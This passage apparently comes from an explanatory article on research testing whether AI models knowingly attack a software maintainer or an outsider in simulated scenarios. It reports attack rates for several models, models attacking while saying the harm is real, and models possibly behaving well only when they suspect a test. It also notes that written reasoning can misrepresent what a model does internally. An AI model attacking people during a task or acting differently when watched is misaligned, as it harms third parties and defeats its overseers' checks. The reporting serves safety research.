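Other models also showed the gap between words and actions found in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But the result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

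They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how often models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, in 8%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. The two models have the same attack rate, but GPT-5.5 might attack without those obstacles.

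Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models could have refrained because they have better aims, such as caring about strangers, or because they behave well when they think someone is checking.

Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely on the models' actions, answers and written reasoning. Chalmers warns that such reasoning is often an inaccurate and incomplete record of what happens inside a model. A more direct test would be to probe whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as real while it was attacking, especially if changing that representation also changed the model's behaviour. Evidence that it represented him as real throughout would favour indifference over motivated reasoning. But the researchers would first have to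 show that the probe detected what the model took to be true, and not just what it wrote in its summary.
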